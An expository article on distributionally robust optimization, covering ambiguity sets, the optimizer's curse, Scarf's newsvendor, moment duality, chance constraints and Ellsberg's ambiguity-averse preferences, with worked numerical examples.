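# Distributionally robust optimization and ambiguity sets in machine learning

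## What it means to optimize against the worst distribution

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method for choosing a decision, or fitting a predictive model, when nobody knows the relevant probabilities exactly. The user specifies a set of probability distributions to guard against, called the ambiguity set, then picks the decision whose expected loss is lowest under the worst distribution in that set. The method comes from operations research, where a typical decision is how much stock to order before anyone knows the demand. Training a machine learning model has the same form, with the model's parameters as the decision and a measure of its prediction errors as the loss.

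### Optimizing under a single distribution

The older approach assumes one distribution and optimizes for it. This is stochastic programming, which Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace to independent work by Beale and Dantzig in 1955. The problem is

$$\min_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(x, Z)],$$

where $x$ is the decision, $Z$ is the uncertain quantity (next month's demand, say, or the next patient to arrive at a clinic), $\ell(x,Z)$ is the loss, and $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average over $Z$ when $Z$ follows the distribution $P$.

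Users rarely have $P$. They have a sample $z_1,\dots,z_n$, and the usual move is to put the sample in $P$'s place, with weight $1/n$ on each observation:

$$\min_{x}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x, z_i).$$

Machine learning researchers call this empirical risk minimization (ERM), and it is what ordinary training does.

For a decision fixed before anyone looks at the data, the sample average is a fair estimate of the true expected loss, as likely to come out too high on average as too low. The trouble starts when the user picks the decision by that same average. Write $\hat L(x)$ for the average loss on the sample, $L(x)$ for the true expected loss, and $\hat x$ for the decision that minimizes $\hat L$. By construction $\hat L(\hat x) \le \hat L(x')$ for any rival decision $x'$. Averaging both sides over all the samples that might have turned up gives $\mathbb{E}[\hat L(\hat x)] \le L(x')$,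 and since this holds for every rival it holds for the best one:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat L(\hat x)] \;\le\; \min_x L(x) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[L(\hat x)].$$

So the loss on the sample is too low on average, while the loss in use can never beat the true optimum. *Smoothed $f$-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) starts from this gap and adds that the probability of the true loss exceeding the estimated loss does not go to zero as the sample grows.

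Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, a name Smith and Winkler (2006) gave it in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest case, three alternatives all have a true value of zero. An analyst estimates each one with an unbiased error of standard deviation 1 and picks the highest. The expected value of that highest estimate is 0.85, so the analyst should expect to be disappointed by that much even though each estimate is unbiased. The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, because the highest estimate then more often belongs to the best alternative. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the paper gives 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart, several times the figures first printed.

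In the three-way tie, the analyst's forecast was wrong, but any other pick would have done equally well. In other settings the choice itself is worse too. In *Optimal versus naive diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared 14 portfolio models, which estimate the returns and risks of assets and then optimize the holdings, with the rule of putting equal money in everything. None of the 14 was consistently better across seven datasets. For a portfolio of 25 assets, calibrated to the US stock market, they estimated that the optimized strategy would need around 3,000 months (250 years) of data to outperform equal weighting.

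A version of this occurs in language-model self-improvement loops, where a system proposes changes to itself, measures them and keeps the best-scoring one. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works through a proposal that makes the system worse by $e$, measured with random noise of standard deviation $e$. The loop accepts the proposal only when the measured effect is positive, which requires noise greater than $e$, and in those cases the noise averages about $1.53e$. An accepted change therefore appears, on average, to improve the system by about $0.53e$ when it actually makes it worse by $e$.

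Kuhn and colleagues treat the optimizer's curse and overfitting, in which a model fits its training sample better than it fits the world, as the same effect. A larger sample reduces it, but more data of the same kind does not reduce a related failure. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case with a treatment level $t$ between 0 and 1, where the true outcome peaks at some level $t_0$ and is zero at $t=1$. The model comes from historical data with treatments spread at random over the whole range. It is accurate and well calibrated on such data, but its predictions are highest at $t=1$, in the one region where it is badly wrong. Optimizing therefore selects $t=1$. When $t_0=0.8$, the model predicts 90% of the best achievable outcome at that treatment level, but the decision-maker gets nothing.

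### Guarding against every value

Robust optimization drops probabilities altogether. The user states a set $\mathcal{Z}$ of values that the uncertain quantity might take, and minimizes the largest loss over that set:

$$\min_{x}\; \max_{z \in \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(x, z).$$

Soyster proposed robust optimization in 1973, but the idea was mostly neglected until the late 1990s. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, show why engineers might want it. They designed an antenna made of 40 concentric rings, choosing a weight for each ring so that the signal was close to 1 in the wanted directions and as weak as possible elsewhere. The optimal design kept the unwanted signal to 0.018. They then multiplied each weight by a random error of at most 0.1%, about what physical components would have, and simulated 100 such antennas. The unwanted signal ranged from 97 to 536. A design that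 allowed for the errors gave 0.065, with or without them.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found the same problem beyond the antenna example. They took 90 problems from a standard library of linear programs, many drawn from real applications, and randomly changed the imprecise-looking coefficients by 0.01%. In 13 of the 90, the original optimal solution then broke some constraint by more than half of its limit.

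When no errors occur, the robust antenna's unwanted signal of 0.065 is worse than the 0.018 of the non-robust design. How much worse depends on the shape of the set. A box allows every weight to go wrong at once in the most damaging direction, and the unwanted signal was then 0.110. The 0.065 came from an ellipsoid, which excludes such coincidences because independent random errors almost never produce them. Here a little probabilistic knowledge led to a much better design, and DRO lets the designer include such knowledge explicitly.

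### The general problem, and an example

DRO keeps the expectation of stochastic programming and the worst case of robust optimization, but takes the worst case over distributions instead of over values:

$$\min_{x}\; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(x, Z)].$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the ambiguity set. Careful texts write "inf" and "sup" for "min" and "max", because the best decision or the worst distribution may be approached without being reached. Herbert Scarf solved an inventory problem of this kind in 1958, long before the present name became common. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022) point out in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization* that stochastic programming and robust optimization are both special cases. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains only the true distribution, the inner maximum is just the expectation under that distribution, and the problem is a stochastic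 program. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains every distribution on the possible values, the worst one puts all its probability on the most damaging value, and the problem is robust optimization.

To see what the ambiguity set does, suppose a market trader must choose between two stalls. Option A, an open-air stall, loses 0 on a dry day and 10 on a wet one. Option B, a covered stall, loses 4 in any weather. If the probability of rain is $p$, option A has an expected loss of $10p$. At the trader's best guess of $p=0.3$, that is 3, which is less than option B's loss of 4, so A is the stochastic programming solution.

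Suppose the trader thinks that $p$ could lie anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. Option A's worst case is $p=0.5$, with an expected loss of 5. Option B still loses 4, so DRO picks B. DRO switches from A to B when the upper end of the interval passes 0.4. A trader who allows for 0.39 takes the open stall, and one who allows for 0.41 takes the covered one, even if both think 0.3 is most likely. The lower end of the interval doesn't affect the choice. The decision therefore depends on how far the set extends in the harmful direction, and the optimization does not test whether the trader chose the set sensibly.

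If the chance of rain really is 0.3, the covered stall costs the trader 1 a day more than the open one. That is conservatism, performance given up in ordinary conditions for protection against unlikely ones. If it is 0.5, the covered stall saves 1 a day. (The taste for known odds over unknown ones has a literature of its own, which grew out of an urn puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961.)

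The worst distribution also depends on the decision. A third option, an umbrella stall, loses 6 on a dry day and nothing on a wet one. Its worst case is $p=0.1$, with an expected loss of 5.4, so the same ambiguity set has a rainy worst case for the open stall and a dry one for the umbrella stall. This is why the maximum is inside the minimum. The user cannot choose one pessimistic forecast and optimize for it in the ordinary way without first knowing which decision it should be the worst case for.

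In return, DRO guarantees that if the true distribution lies in $\mathcal{P}$, the true expected loss of any decision is at most its worst-case loss over $\mathcal{P}$. The value DRO reports is then pessimistic if anything, whereas the optimizer's curse makes estimates too optimistic. But sets small enough to be useful often miss the true distribution. In inventory experiments, *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (2026) finds that costs on fresh data still exceed the predicted costs on average under two forms of DRO. The gap is markedly smaller for the form whose ambiguity set varies with the decision, but that form takes more computing time. The paper describes the remaining gap as typical of DRO models, but still credits them with outperforming classical stochastic programs.

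Researchers build ambiguity sets in three main ways. A moment set contains every distribution whose mean and covariance equal or are close to given values, whatever its shape. A divergence set contains the distributions that reweight the observed data by no more than a stated amount, so the worst case gives hard examples more weight. A Wasserstein set contains the distributions reached by moving the observed data points a limited average distance, so the worst case can include values absent from the sample. Divergence and Wasserstein sets are centred on a nominal distribution, usually the sample, and a radius sets how far they extend from it. When the set is centred on the sample and the radius is zero, DRO is the same as ERM.

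### How deployment data can differ from training data

The trader's forecast could be wrong because the record was short or because the weather changed. Machine learning researchers call the second problem distribution shift and classify it by which part of the distribution changes. Here $X$ denotes a model's inputs and $Y$ the outcome it predicts.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) constructed one from US census data from California, where the task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained models on a sample in which 80% of people were 25 or younger and tested them on one in which only 20% were. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and their decomposition attributed none of the fall to a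 change in the relation between a person's characteristics and income. Imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions, has the same problem. According to *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (2026), the recorded actions may all be the expert's own while the recorded situations appear in different proportions from those the expert would normally meet.

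A subpopulation shift changes only the proportions of groups in the data. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) models the training and test data as mixtures of the same $K$ group distributions with different weights, and notes that ERM does not account for changes in the weights. Suppose a speech recognizer errs on 5% of words from speakers of a common accent and 40% from speakers of a rare one. If the rare accent makes up a tenth of the training data, the average error is 8.5%, which looks acceptable. In a town where half the speakers have the rare accent, the average error is 22.5%, although the error rate for each group is unchanged.

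Conditional shift is the hardest of these to treat, because the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes. Liu and colleagues trained an income classifier on 20,000 Californians and applied it in Puerto Rico. Accuracy dropped from 81.7% to 71.4%, and they attributed 89% of the drop to conditional shift, meaning that people with the same recorded age, schooling and occupation had different chances of a high income in the two places. They then added English proficiency, which the original data had left out, and accuracy in Puerto Rico rose to 79.7%, compared with 81.8% in California.

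That repair suggests the categories are less separate than their definitions imply. The proportions of fluent and non-fluent speakers differ between California and Puerto Rico. If the data omit fluency, a change in these proportions appears as a conditional shift, but most of it becomes a shift in the inputs once fluency is included. Liu and colleagues think missing variables explain why conditional shift is common in tables of records about people. They expect less of it in images, where human labellers can usually see what they need to assign the label. Under conditional shift, a model may have to get worse in one place to get better in another, and the training data may hold little information about the new place.

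### Two aims

DRO can therefore correct for a finite sample when the population stays the same, or prepare for a population that changes, and these two purposes call for different ambiguity sets.

Suppose the trader's estimate of 0.3 comes from 100 recorded days, 30 of them wet. The usual 95% margin of error is about 0.09, so the interval's upper end is 0.39, where the open stall is still slightly better. With only 50 recorded days the upper end is about 0.43, and the covered stall is better there. With 10,000 days the margin is under 0.01, so the set shrinks almost to the estimate, as it should, because little sampling uncertainty remains. But if the trader is moving to another town, 10,000 days of weather from the old town do not narrow the possibilities in the new one, and the right size for the set depends on how different the two climates are.

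Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, observe that most theoretical guarantees for DRO concern the first purpose. They require the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows, which makes DRO a treatment for overfitting and leaves large shifts outside its scope. For ERM, Li and colleagues bound the excess loss in the new population by

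$$L \cdot d(P_S, P_T) + C_n,$$

where $d(P_S,P_T)$ is the Wasserstein distance between the source population and the target, $L$ is a limit on how fast the loss can change as a data point moves, and $C_n$ collects the remaining terms, among them the sampling error. More data from the source reduces the sampling error and leaves the first term where it was. They also give an example in which the loss really does grow in proportion to the distance, so a cleverer proof could not remove that dependence.

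Methods for handling bad training data are often called "robust" too, but they address a separate problem. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two problems by timing. Overfitting and distribution shift cause harm after the decision, when the model is applied to new data, so it makes sense to prepare for the worst case. Outliers and recording errors enter the sample before the decision, and the statistician can try to undo them. The natural formula then minimizes over both models and distributions, searching among plausible clean versions of the data for the one that the model fits best. On the same sample, DRO can give a few extreme losses more weight while an outlier-removing estimator gives them less, and one cannot tell from the numbers alone whether those cases are mistakes or a small group of people whom the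 model serves badly.

Li and colleagues note that reliable learning under arbitrary, unknown distribution shifts is generally impossible. Some information about the size or direction of the shift has to come from outside the training sample.

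## 1958 to 2014: sets defined by mean and variance

Scarf's 1958 paper, *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*, concerns a seller who must order stock before knowing the demand, and who knows only the demand's mean and standard deviation. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. The ambiguity set is a moment set, which here contains every demand distribution with that mean and standard deviation, whatever its shape. Scarf showed that the worst distribution in the set is easy to find, and that the order with the highest worst-case expected profit has a short formula.

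### Scarf's newsvendor

The newsvendor buys each copy at cost $c$ and sells it at price $p$. An order of $q$ copies with demand $D$ earns $p\min(q,D)-cq$. If the newsvendor knew the distribution of demand, one more copy would be worth ordering if $p$ times the chance of selling it exceeded $c$. The best order is therefore the level that demand stays at or below with probability $1-c/p$, which operations researchers call the critical ratio. With a price of 10 and a cost of 2, the ratio is 0.8. If demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 30, the best order is about 125.

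Now drop the normal curve and keep only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Sales equal demand minus lost sales, $\min(q,D)=D-(D-q)^+$, where $(D-q)^+$ is the unmet demand, or zero if there is none. Average demand is fixed at $\mu$, so the only thing that varies across the set is the average of the lost sales. Gallego and Moon published a very compact proof of Scarf's rule in *The distribution free newsboy problem* (1993). It rests on one inequality:

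$$\mathbb{E}(D-q)^+ = \tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}|D-q|-(q-\mu)\big)\;\le\;\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\sigma^2+(q-\mu)^2}-(q-\mu)\Big).$$

The inequality holds because an average absolute deviation never exceeds the root-mean-square deviation. The two are equal when demand is always the same distance from $q$, so the worst distribution has two values, one below $q$ and one equally far above it.

The worst-case profit is then

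$$p\mu-cq-\frac p2\Big(\sqrt{\sigma^2+(q-\mu)^2}-(q-\mu)\Big),$$

which is concave in $q$. Setting its derivative to zero gives $(q-\mu)/\sqrt{\sigma^2+(q-\mu)^2}=1-2c/p$, and solving for $q$ gives Scarf's rule:

$$q^*=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{p-c}{c}}-\sqrt{\frac{c}{p-c}}\right).$$

With mean 100, standard deviation 30, price 10 and cost 2, the square roots are 2 and 0.5, so the order is 122.5. The worst-case demand distribution for that order is 85 with probability 0.8 and 160 with probability 0.2, which has mean 100 and standard deviation 30. Expected sales are then 92.5, so revenue is 925, the order costs 245, and the worst-case expected profit is 680. Ordering the mean of 100 would guarantee an expected profit of only 650.

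The protection is cheap here. If demand really is normal, the best order earns about 716.0 on average and Scarf's order earns about 715.7.

The robust order can also be larger than the normal newsvendor's. If the cost falls to 1, Scarf's rule gives an order of 140, compared with 138 under normal demand. A missed sale now costs 9 and an unsold copy costs 1, so the worst distribution has occasional large demand (190, one day in ten), and ordering more stock protects against it. At a cost of 0.10, the robust order is about 248, compared with 170 under normal demand.

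When copies are expensive, the rule can lead the newsvendor to order nothing. *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (Das, Dhara and Natarajan, 2018) gives the full solution when demand cannot be negative, a constraint the formula above ignores. For small orders, the worst distribution in the example has zero demand with probability 0.083 and demand of 109 otherwise, so each copy brings in 9.17 on average. The robust newsvendor orders nothing if a copy costs more than 9.17, but orders 54.5 copies if it costs slightly less.

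Wang, Glynn and Ye (2016) object that the two-point distribution is unrealistic, so the newsvendor may be guarding against a scenario that will never happen and doing badly in the likely ones. Das and colleagues reply that the order is what matters in practice. They show that Scarf's order, for every price and cost, is also the best order under one fixed smooth distribution, a Student $t$ with two degrees of freedom and low values set to zero. Its upper tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite.

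This explains where the rule does well. Scarf found that its orders were very close to the optimal ones for normally distributed demand when the critical ratio was between 0.05 and 0.95. The rule fits exponential demand less well: with a mean of 50 and a critical ratio of 0.6, the optimal order is 46 and Scarf's is 60. At high critical ratios, where running out is expensive, Das and colleagues mixed a little heavy-tailed demand into exponential or lognormal demand and found that Scarf-type orders did better than orders computed for the original distribution.

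### How duality makes the worst case finite

The inequality used for the newsvendor problem applies only to that problem's loss. The general method is moment duality, which Kuhn and colleagues credit to Isii's work in the early 1960s.

For a fixed decision, the problem is to find the distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ that maximizes the expected loss $\mathbb{E}[\ell(Z)]$. The unknowns are the probabilities of all possible values, so there are infinitely many, but the problem is linear in them. They must satisfy only three equations: they sum to one, and they have the given mean and second moment. This linear problem therefore has a partner, called its dual, with three unknowns and infinitely many conditions.

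Here the dual has a picture. Draw the loss as a function of $z$, and choose a quadratic curve $\lambda_0+\lambda_1 z+\lambda_2 z^2$ that lies on or above it everywhere. The average loss is then at most the average of the curve, which is $\lambda_0+\lambda_1\mu+\lambda_2(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$ for every distribution in the set. Any such curve therefore gives an upper bound on the worst case, and the dual problem is to find the lowest one:

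$$\min_{\lambda_0,\lambda_1,\lambda_2}\;\lambda_0+\lambda_1\mu+\lambda_2(\mu^2+\sigma^2)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lambda_0+\lambda_1 z+\lambda_2 z^2\ge \ell(z)\ \text{for all } z.$$

The lowest bound equals the worst case under two mild conditions: the variance is positive, and no distribution has an expected loss of minus infinity.

For the order of 122.5, the best curve is $(z-85)^2/150$. It is never negative, and it exceeds $z-122.5$ by exactly $(z-160)^2/150$, so it is never below the lost sales. Its average is $(30^2+15^2)/150=7.5$ for any demand with mean 100 and standard deviation 30. Average lost sales are therefore at most 7.5 for any such demand, and the two-point demand reaches this bound. The curve touches the loss only at 85 and 160. A worst-case distribution can put probability only on these points, because the loss is below the curve everywhere else. This is why the worst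 cases of moment sets are so often distributions on a few isolated values.

The dual still has one condition for each value of $z$. When the loss consists of straight pieces, each piece requires some quadratic $a+bz+cz^2$ to be non-negative everywhere, and that holds exactly when the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b/2\\ b/2 & c\end{pmatrix}$$

has no negative eigenvalue. One matrix condition thus replaces infinitely many inequalities. With $d$ uncertain quantities the matrices have $d+1$ rows, and a loss with $K$ linear pieces needs $K$ of them. Minimizing a linear function under such conditions is called semidefinite programming, and standard solvers do it in polynomial time. The user's own minimization over decisions then merges with the minimization over $\lambda$, and the min-max problem becomes a single convex minimization.

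### Estimated means and covariances

Scarf's newsvendor knows the mean and standard deviation exactly, but real users estimate them. Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, put confidence bounds around the estimates. (According to Rahimian and Mehrotra, this paper is also where the name "distributionally robust optimization" took hold.) With sample mean $\hat\mu$ and sample covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, the set contains every distribution on a given range of outcomes that satisfies

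$$(\mathbb{E}[Z]-\hat\mu)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbb{E}[Z]-\hat\mu)\le\gamma_1,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(Z-\hat\mu)(Z-\hat\mu)^\top\big]\preceq\gamma_2\hat\Sigma .$$

The condition on the left keeps the true mean inside an ellipsoid around the estimate. The condition on the right caps the spread in every direction. For a portfolio, this means the variance of any mix of assets is at most $\gamma_2$ times the sample estimate. Delage and Ye used concentration inequalities, which bound how far a sample average is likely to be from the true mean, to choose $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired probability. The worst-case loss is then an upper bound on the true expected loss with at least that probability. For outcomes in a bounded region, $\gamma_1$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and $\gamma_2 - 1$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the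 sample size. For piecewise linear losses, duality again gives a semidefinite program.

Delage (2011), in *On a Class of Uncertainty Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, reported a test on 30 stocks with prices from 1992 to 2007. Across 300 experiments, the robust portfolio beat the stochastic programming portfolio 79% of the time, and Delage put the average improvement at 67%. However, the stochastic programming method used the past sample as the true distribution, and the comparison with equal weighting by DeMiguel and colleagues suggests that portfolios optimized this way are weak baselines.

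Delage's airline example came out differently. An airline commits to a fleet 10 to 20 years ahead and assigns aircraft to flights later, once it knows prices and costs. Because it can adapt, variation in prices helps it on average. The moment set puts an upper bound on the variance but no lower bound, so it includes the distribution in which every price always equals its mean, which is the worst one for this airline. The robust fleet is therefore the one planned on average prices. In three test cases, the largest with 535 flights, Delage calculated that planning this way could cost at most 6%, 1% and 8% of profits compared with knowing the full distribution. In the largest case, the robust fleet took 30 seconds to compute, against 6 hours for the stochastic program. An airline that also cared about bad years would need a loss function that penalized them.

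Delage and Ye's guarantee holds for any bounded distribution, but it requires large values of $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus showed in *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (2014) that much smaller values carry the same guarantee. *Combating Conservativeness in Data-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty* (2019) tuned the size of the set on held-out data. In its moment-set experiments, the best choice was to set the moments equal to their estimates, with no widening. This improved the objective by 0.6 to 0.9, on an optimum of about −2.7, compared with a standard 95% confidence region, and the solutions still met their constraint in every trial. A set with exact moments has plenty of slack to absorb errors in the estimates because it includes every distribution with that mean and covariance, even extreme two-point ones.

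### Limits that must hold with high probability

Many engineering problems have a limit that the system should rarely break. A chance constraint requires the system to stay within the limit with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The robust version requires this under every distribution in the ambiguity set.

A grid operator might schedule power over a line that can carry 100 megawatts (MW). The flow varies with the wind, with a standard deviation of 5 MW, and the operator accepts an overload 5% of the time. If the flow is normally distributed, its mean must stay at least 1.645 standard deviations below the limit, so the operator can schedule up to 91.8 MW.

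For an arbitrary distribution the duality argument gives the margin. Place the limit $k$ standard deviations above the mean, and count a loss of 1 when the flow reaches it and 0 otherwise. The quadratic

$$\left(\frac{z-\mu+\sigma/k}{k\sigma+\sigma/k}\right)^2$$

is never negative and is at least 1 from the limit upwards, so its average bounds the overload probability. That average works out to $1/(1+k^2)$. A two-point distribution attains it, so the bound cannot be improved. Setting it equal to $\varepsilon$ gives

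$$k=\sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}},$$

which is 4.36 at 5%. The operator may now schedule only 78.2 MW, and gives up 13.6 MW of the line for protection against all shapes. At 1% the factor is 9.95, against 2.33 for a normal flow.

Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2006), in *On Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Linear Programs*, showed how to build such margins into optimization. If the decision $x$ is a vector and the uncertain load is $x^\top Z$, the constraint becomes $x^\top\mu+k\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma x}\le b$. This is a second-order cone constraint, a convex type that solvers handle even faster than semidefinite ones. The normal distribution leads to the same formula with a smaller $k$, so robustness adds no computing time. In some problems it even reduces computing time, because checking an exact probability in many dimensions requires a hard integral. *Uncertainty quantification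 and chance constrained programming* (2015) points out that moment duality can make the worst-case probability tractable where the exact one is not.

Real grids have many lines, and a joint chance constraint requires all their limits to hold at once with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Ten separate constraints at 5% do not guarantee 95% jointly, since some line could then overload up to half the time. Allowing each line only a 0.5% chance of overload does guarantee it, but the robust factor at 0.5% is 14.1, so the operator could schedule only 29.5 MW on each line. If one weather front overloads all ten lines together, the ten failures are a single event, and adding their probabilities counts that event ten times.

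A better treatment must account for how the failures overlap. For a fixed schedule, duality still gives the worst-case probability. When the schedule is also a variable, the dual conditions contain products of the schedule and the dual variables, and the problem is no longer convex. Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2022), in *Chance-constrained optimization under limited distributional information*, count chance-constrained programs among the most difficult classes of optimization problem.

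Zymler, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Distributionally robust joint chance constraints with second-order moment information*, replaced the probability of an overload with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst $\varepsilon$ fraction of cases. If the worst 5% of excesses over the limit average zero or less, an overload has at most a 5% chance, so the CVaR condition is safe, though generally stricter than necessary. For a single linear limit, they proved that the CVaR and probability conditions are equivalent when each must hold for every distribution in a moment set. For joint constraints, they gave each limit a positive scaling factor and took the CVaR of the largest scaled excess. With fixed factors this is a semidefinite program, and an algorithm can then improve the factors step by step. In a test on water reservoir control, their method outperformed two standard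 approximations, including the splitting rule above.

### The minimax probability machine

Lanckriet, El Ghaoui, Bhattacharyya and Jordan introduced the minimax probability machine in 2001 and 2002, an early use of the same bound in machine learning. This classifier separates two classes using only each class's mean and covariance. It maximizes the share of points it is guaranteed to classify correctly, whatever the shapes of the two distributions.

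Let the classes have means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and covariances $\Sigma_1,\Sigma_2$, and let the boundary be $a^\top z=b$. If each class's mean lies $\kappa$ of its own standard deviations from the boundary, the one-sided bound guarantees an accuracy of at least $\kappa^2/(1+\kappa^2)$ on each class. The best direction $a$ therefore maximizes

$$\kappa=\frac{a^\top(\mu_1-\mu_2)}{\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma_1a}+\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma_2a}},$$

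and finding it is a second-order cone problem. Geometrically, one inflates an ellipsoid around each mean at the same rate until the two touch, and draws the boundary between them.

Suppose each example has a single measurement, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in one class and mean 6 and standard deviation 2 in the other. Then $\kappa=6/3=2$, the boundary is at 2, and the accuracy on each class is guaranteed to be at least 80%. If both classes are normally distributed, the accuracy is 97.7%. The boundary is sensible although the guarantee is very loose, much as Scarf's order was reasonable although its worst case was odd.

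Lanckriet and colleagues found the method competitive with support vector machines, the leading classifiers of the time, once they extended it to curved boundaries. They also allowed for errors in the estimated covariances, which amounted to adding a constant to the diagonal of each covariance matrix. Statisticians already did this as a form of regularization, a penalty or limit that keeps a model simple.

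### What the moments leave out

Moment sets remain useful when data holders will share only summary statistics. Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the example of a lender that supplements its own loan records with noisy aggregate figures from a credit bureau. They protect against the distributions consistent with every source, so the ambiguity set is the intersection of several sets. When they trained a classifier from noisy moments and histograms, using the intersection instead of a single set roughly halved the shortfall from the best achievable result.

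When a user has the individual records, a moment set discards most of the information in them. For example, normal demand with mean 100 and standard deviation 30 is in the same Scarf set as demand that is always either 85 or 160 with that mean and standard deviation. Both distributions stay in the set even though a few weeks of sales would tell them apart.

Users can add information about the distribution's shape, but they have to know that it is true. If the operator knows that the flow on the line has a single peak, the 5% margin falls from 4.36 standard deviations to about 2.81. In *Distributionally Robust Convex Optimization*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Sim (2014) built a general framework for adding such information, in which a user can specify conditions on the mean and how much probability lies in each of several regions. The problem stays tractable if any two regions are either nested or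 disjoint, and the paper gives conservative approximations for other cases.

More data does not fix this defect. As the sample grows, Delage and Ye's bounds converge to the true mean and covariance, and their set converges to all the distributions that share them. A newsvendor with a century of normally distributed sales would still order 122.5 and receive a guarantee of 680, although the best order earns 716. Kuhn and colleagues give this as the reason researchers turned, from 2013 on, to sets centred on the sample, whose radius can shrink to zero as the sample grows.

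## From 1961: ambiguity-averse preferences and the worst-case rule

Scarf's newsvendor took the worst case because the demand distribution was unknown. Economists came to the same formula by studying how people bet when they do not know the odds. Around 1960 the leading theory, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, held that a rational person still acts on definite probabilities, even if they are only personal ones. Savage derived this from a few rules for consistent choice. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* described bets in which sensible people deliberately break those rules.

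### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. A player first chooses between winning 100 dollars if it is red and winning 100 dollars if it is black. The player then chooses between winning 100 dollars if it is red or yellow and winning 100 dollars if it is black or yellow. The most common answers are red for the first choice and black or yellow for the second.

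No set of definite probabilities explains both answers. Betting on red over black implies that the player thinks red is more likely than black, but betting on black or yellow over red or yellow implies the opposite, since yellow wins either way. The two answers violate Savage's "sure-thing principle", under which a player should ignore any outcome that pays the same under both options.

The chance of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3, which gives an ambiguity set. The expected prize of each bet over that set is:

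| Bet | Lowest | With 30 black and 30 yellow | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Black | 0 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Red or yellow | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 |
| Black or yellow | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

A player who ranks bets by their lowest expected value picks the bet on red (33.3 against 0) and then the bet on black or yellow (66.7 against 33.3), as most people do. Each of the four bets pays zero on some ball, so taking the worst case over balls, as robust optimization would, doesn't explain these choices.

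Ellsberg collected the answers informally, but cited a nearly identical experiment by John Chipman with similar results. Many people, including Savage, kept their answers even after Ellsberg showed them the conflict.

Ellsberg did not think people look only at the worst case. In another version, players choose between an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and an urn with 100 balls in unknown proportion. Most prefer the known urn, and many still do when it has 49 winning balls and 51 losing ones, but they switch as its odds get worse. A player who judged the unknown urn by its worst possible composition would choose the known urn even if it had only one winning ball, because the unknown urn might have none.

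Ellsberg's own rule therefore scores each bet by

$$\rho\times\text{(expected prize at the best guess)}+(1-\rho)\times\text{(lowest expected prize)},$$

where $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the player's confidence in the best guess. If the best guess is 30 black and 30 yellow and $\rho$ is 1/4, the bets in the table score 33.3, 8.3, 41.7 and 66.7, which again gives the common answers. This score is itself a worst case over a smaller set. Move every distribution a quarter of the way towards the best guess, and the chance of black runs from 1/12 to 7/12 instead of from 0 to 2/3. The lowest expected prizes over that interval are exactly Ellsberg's scores.

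Ellsberg also imagined an exasperated defender of Savage replying that the best guess already gives the bad possibilities their proper weight, so the player is double counting them and should stop "whining about how little you really know". Ellsberg's player answers that the best guess would do for a bet of pennies, but that when the stakes are high, it is reasonable to ask how bad the expected result could plausibly be and to prefer an option that depends less on the guess. Ellsberg conceded that this habit favours familiar actions over new ones, sometimes even when the familiar ones are very risky.

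### The axioms behind the minimum

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (a working paper, published in a journal in 1989), found the rules of choice that lead to ranking options by their minimum expected utility over a set of probability distributions. In their framework, an option assigns a lottery with known odds to each state of the world, such as each colour of ball. Two options can then be mixed. In a half-and-half mixture of the black bet and the yellow bet, for example, a fair coin decides which colour the bet is on.

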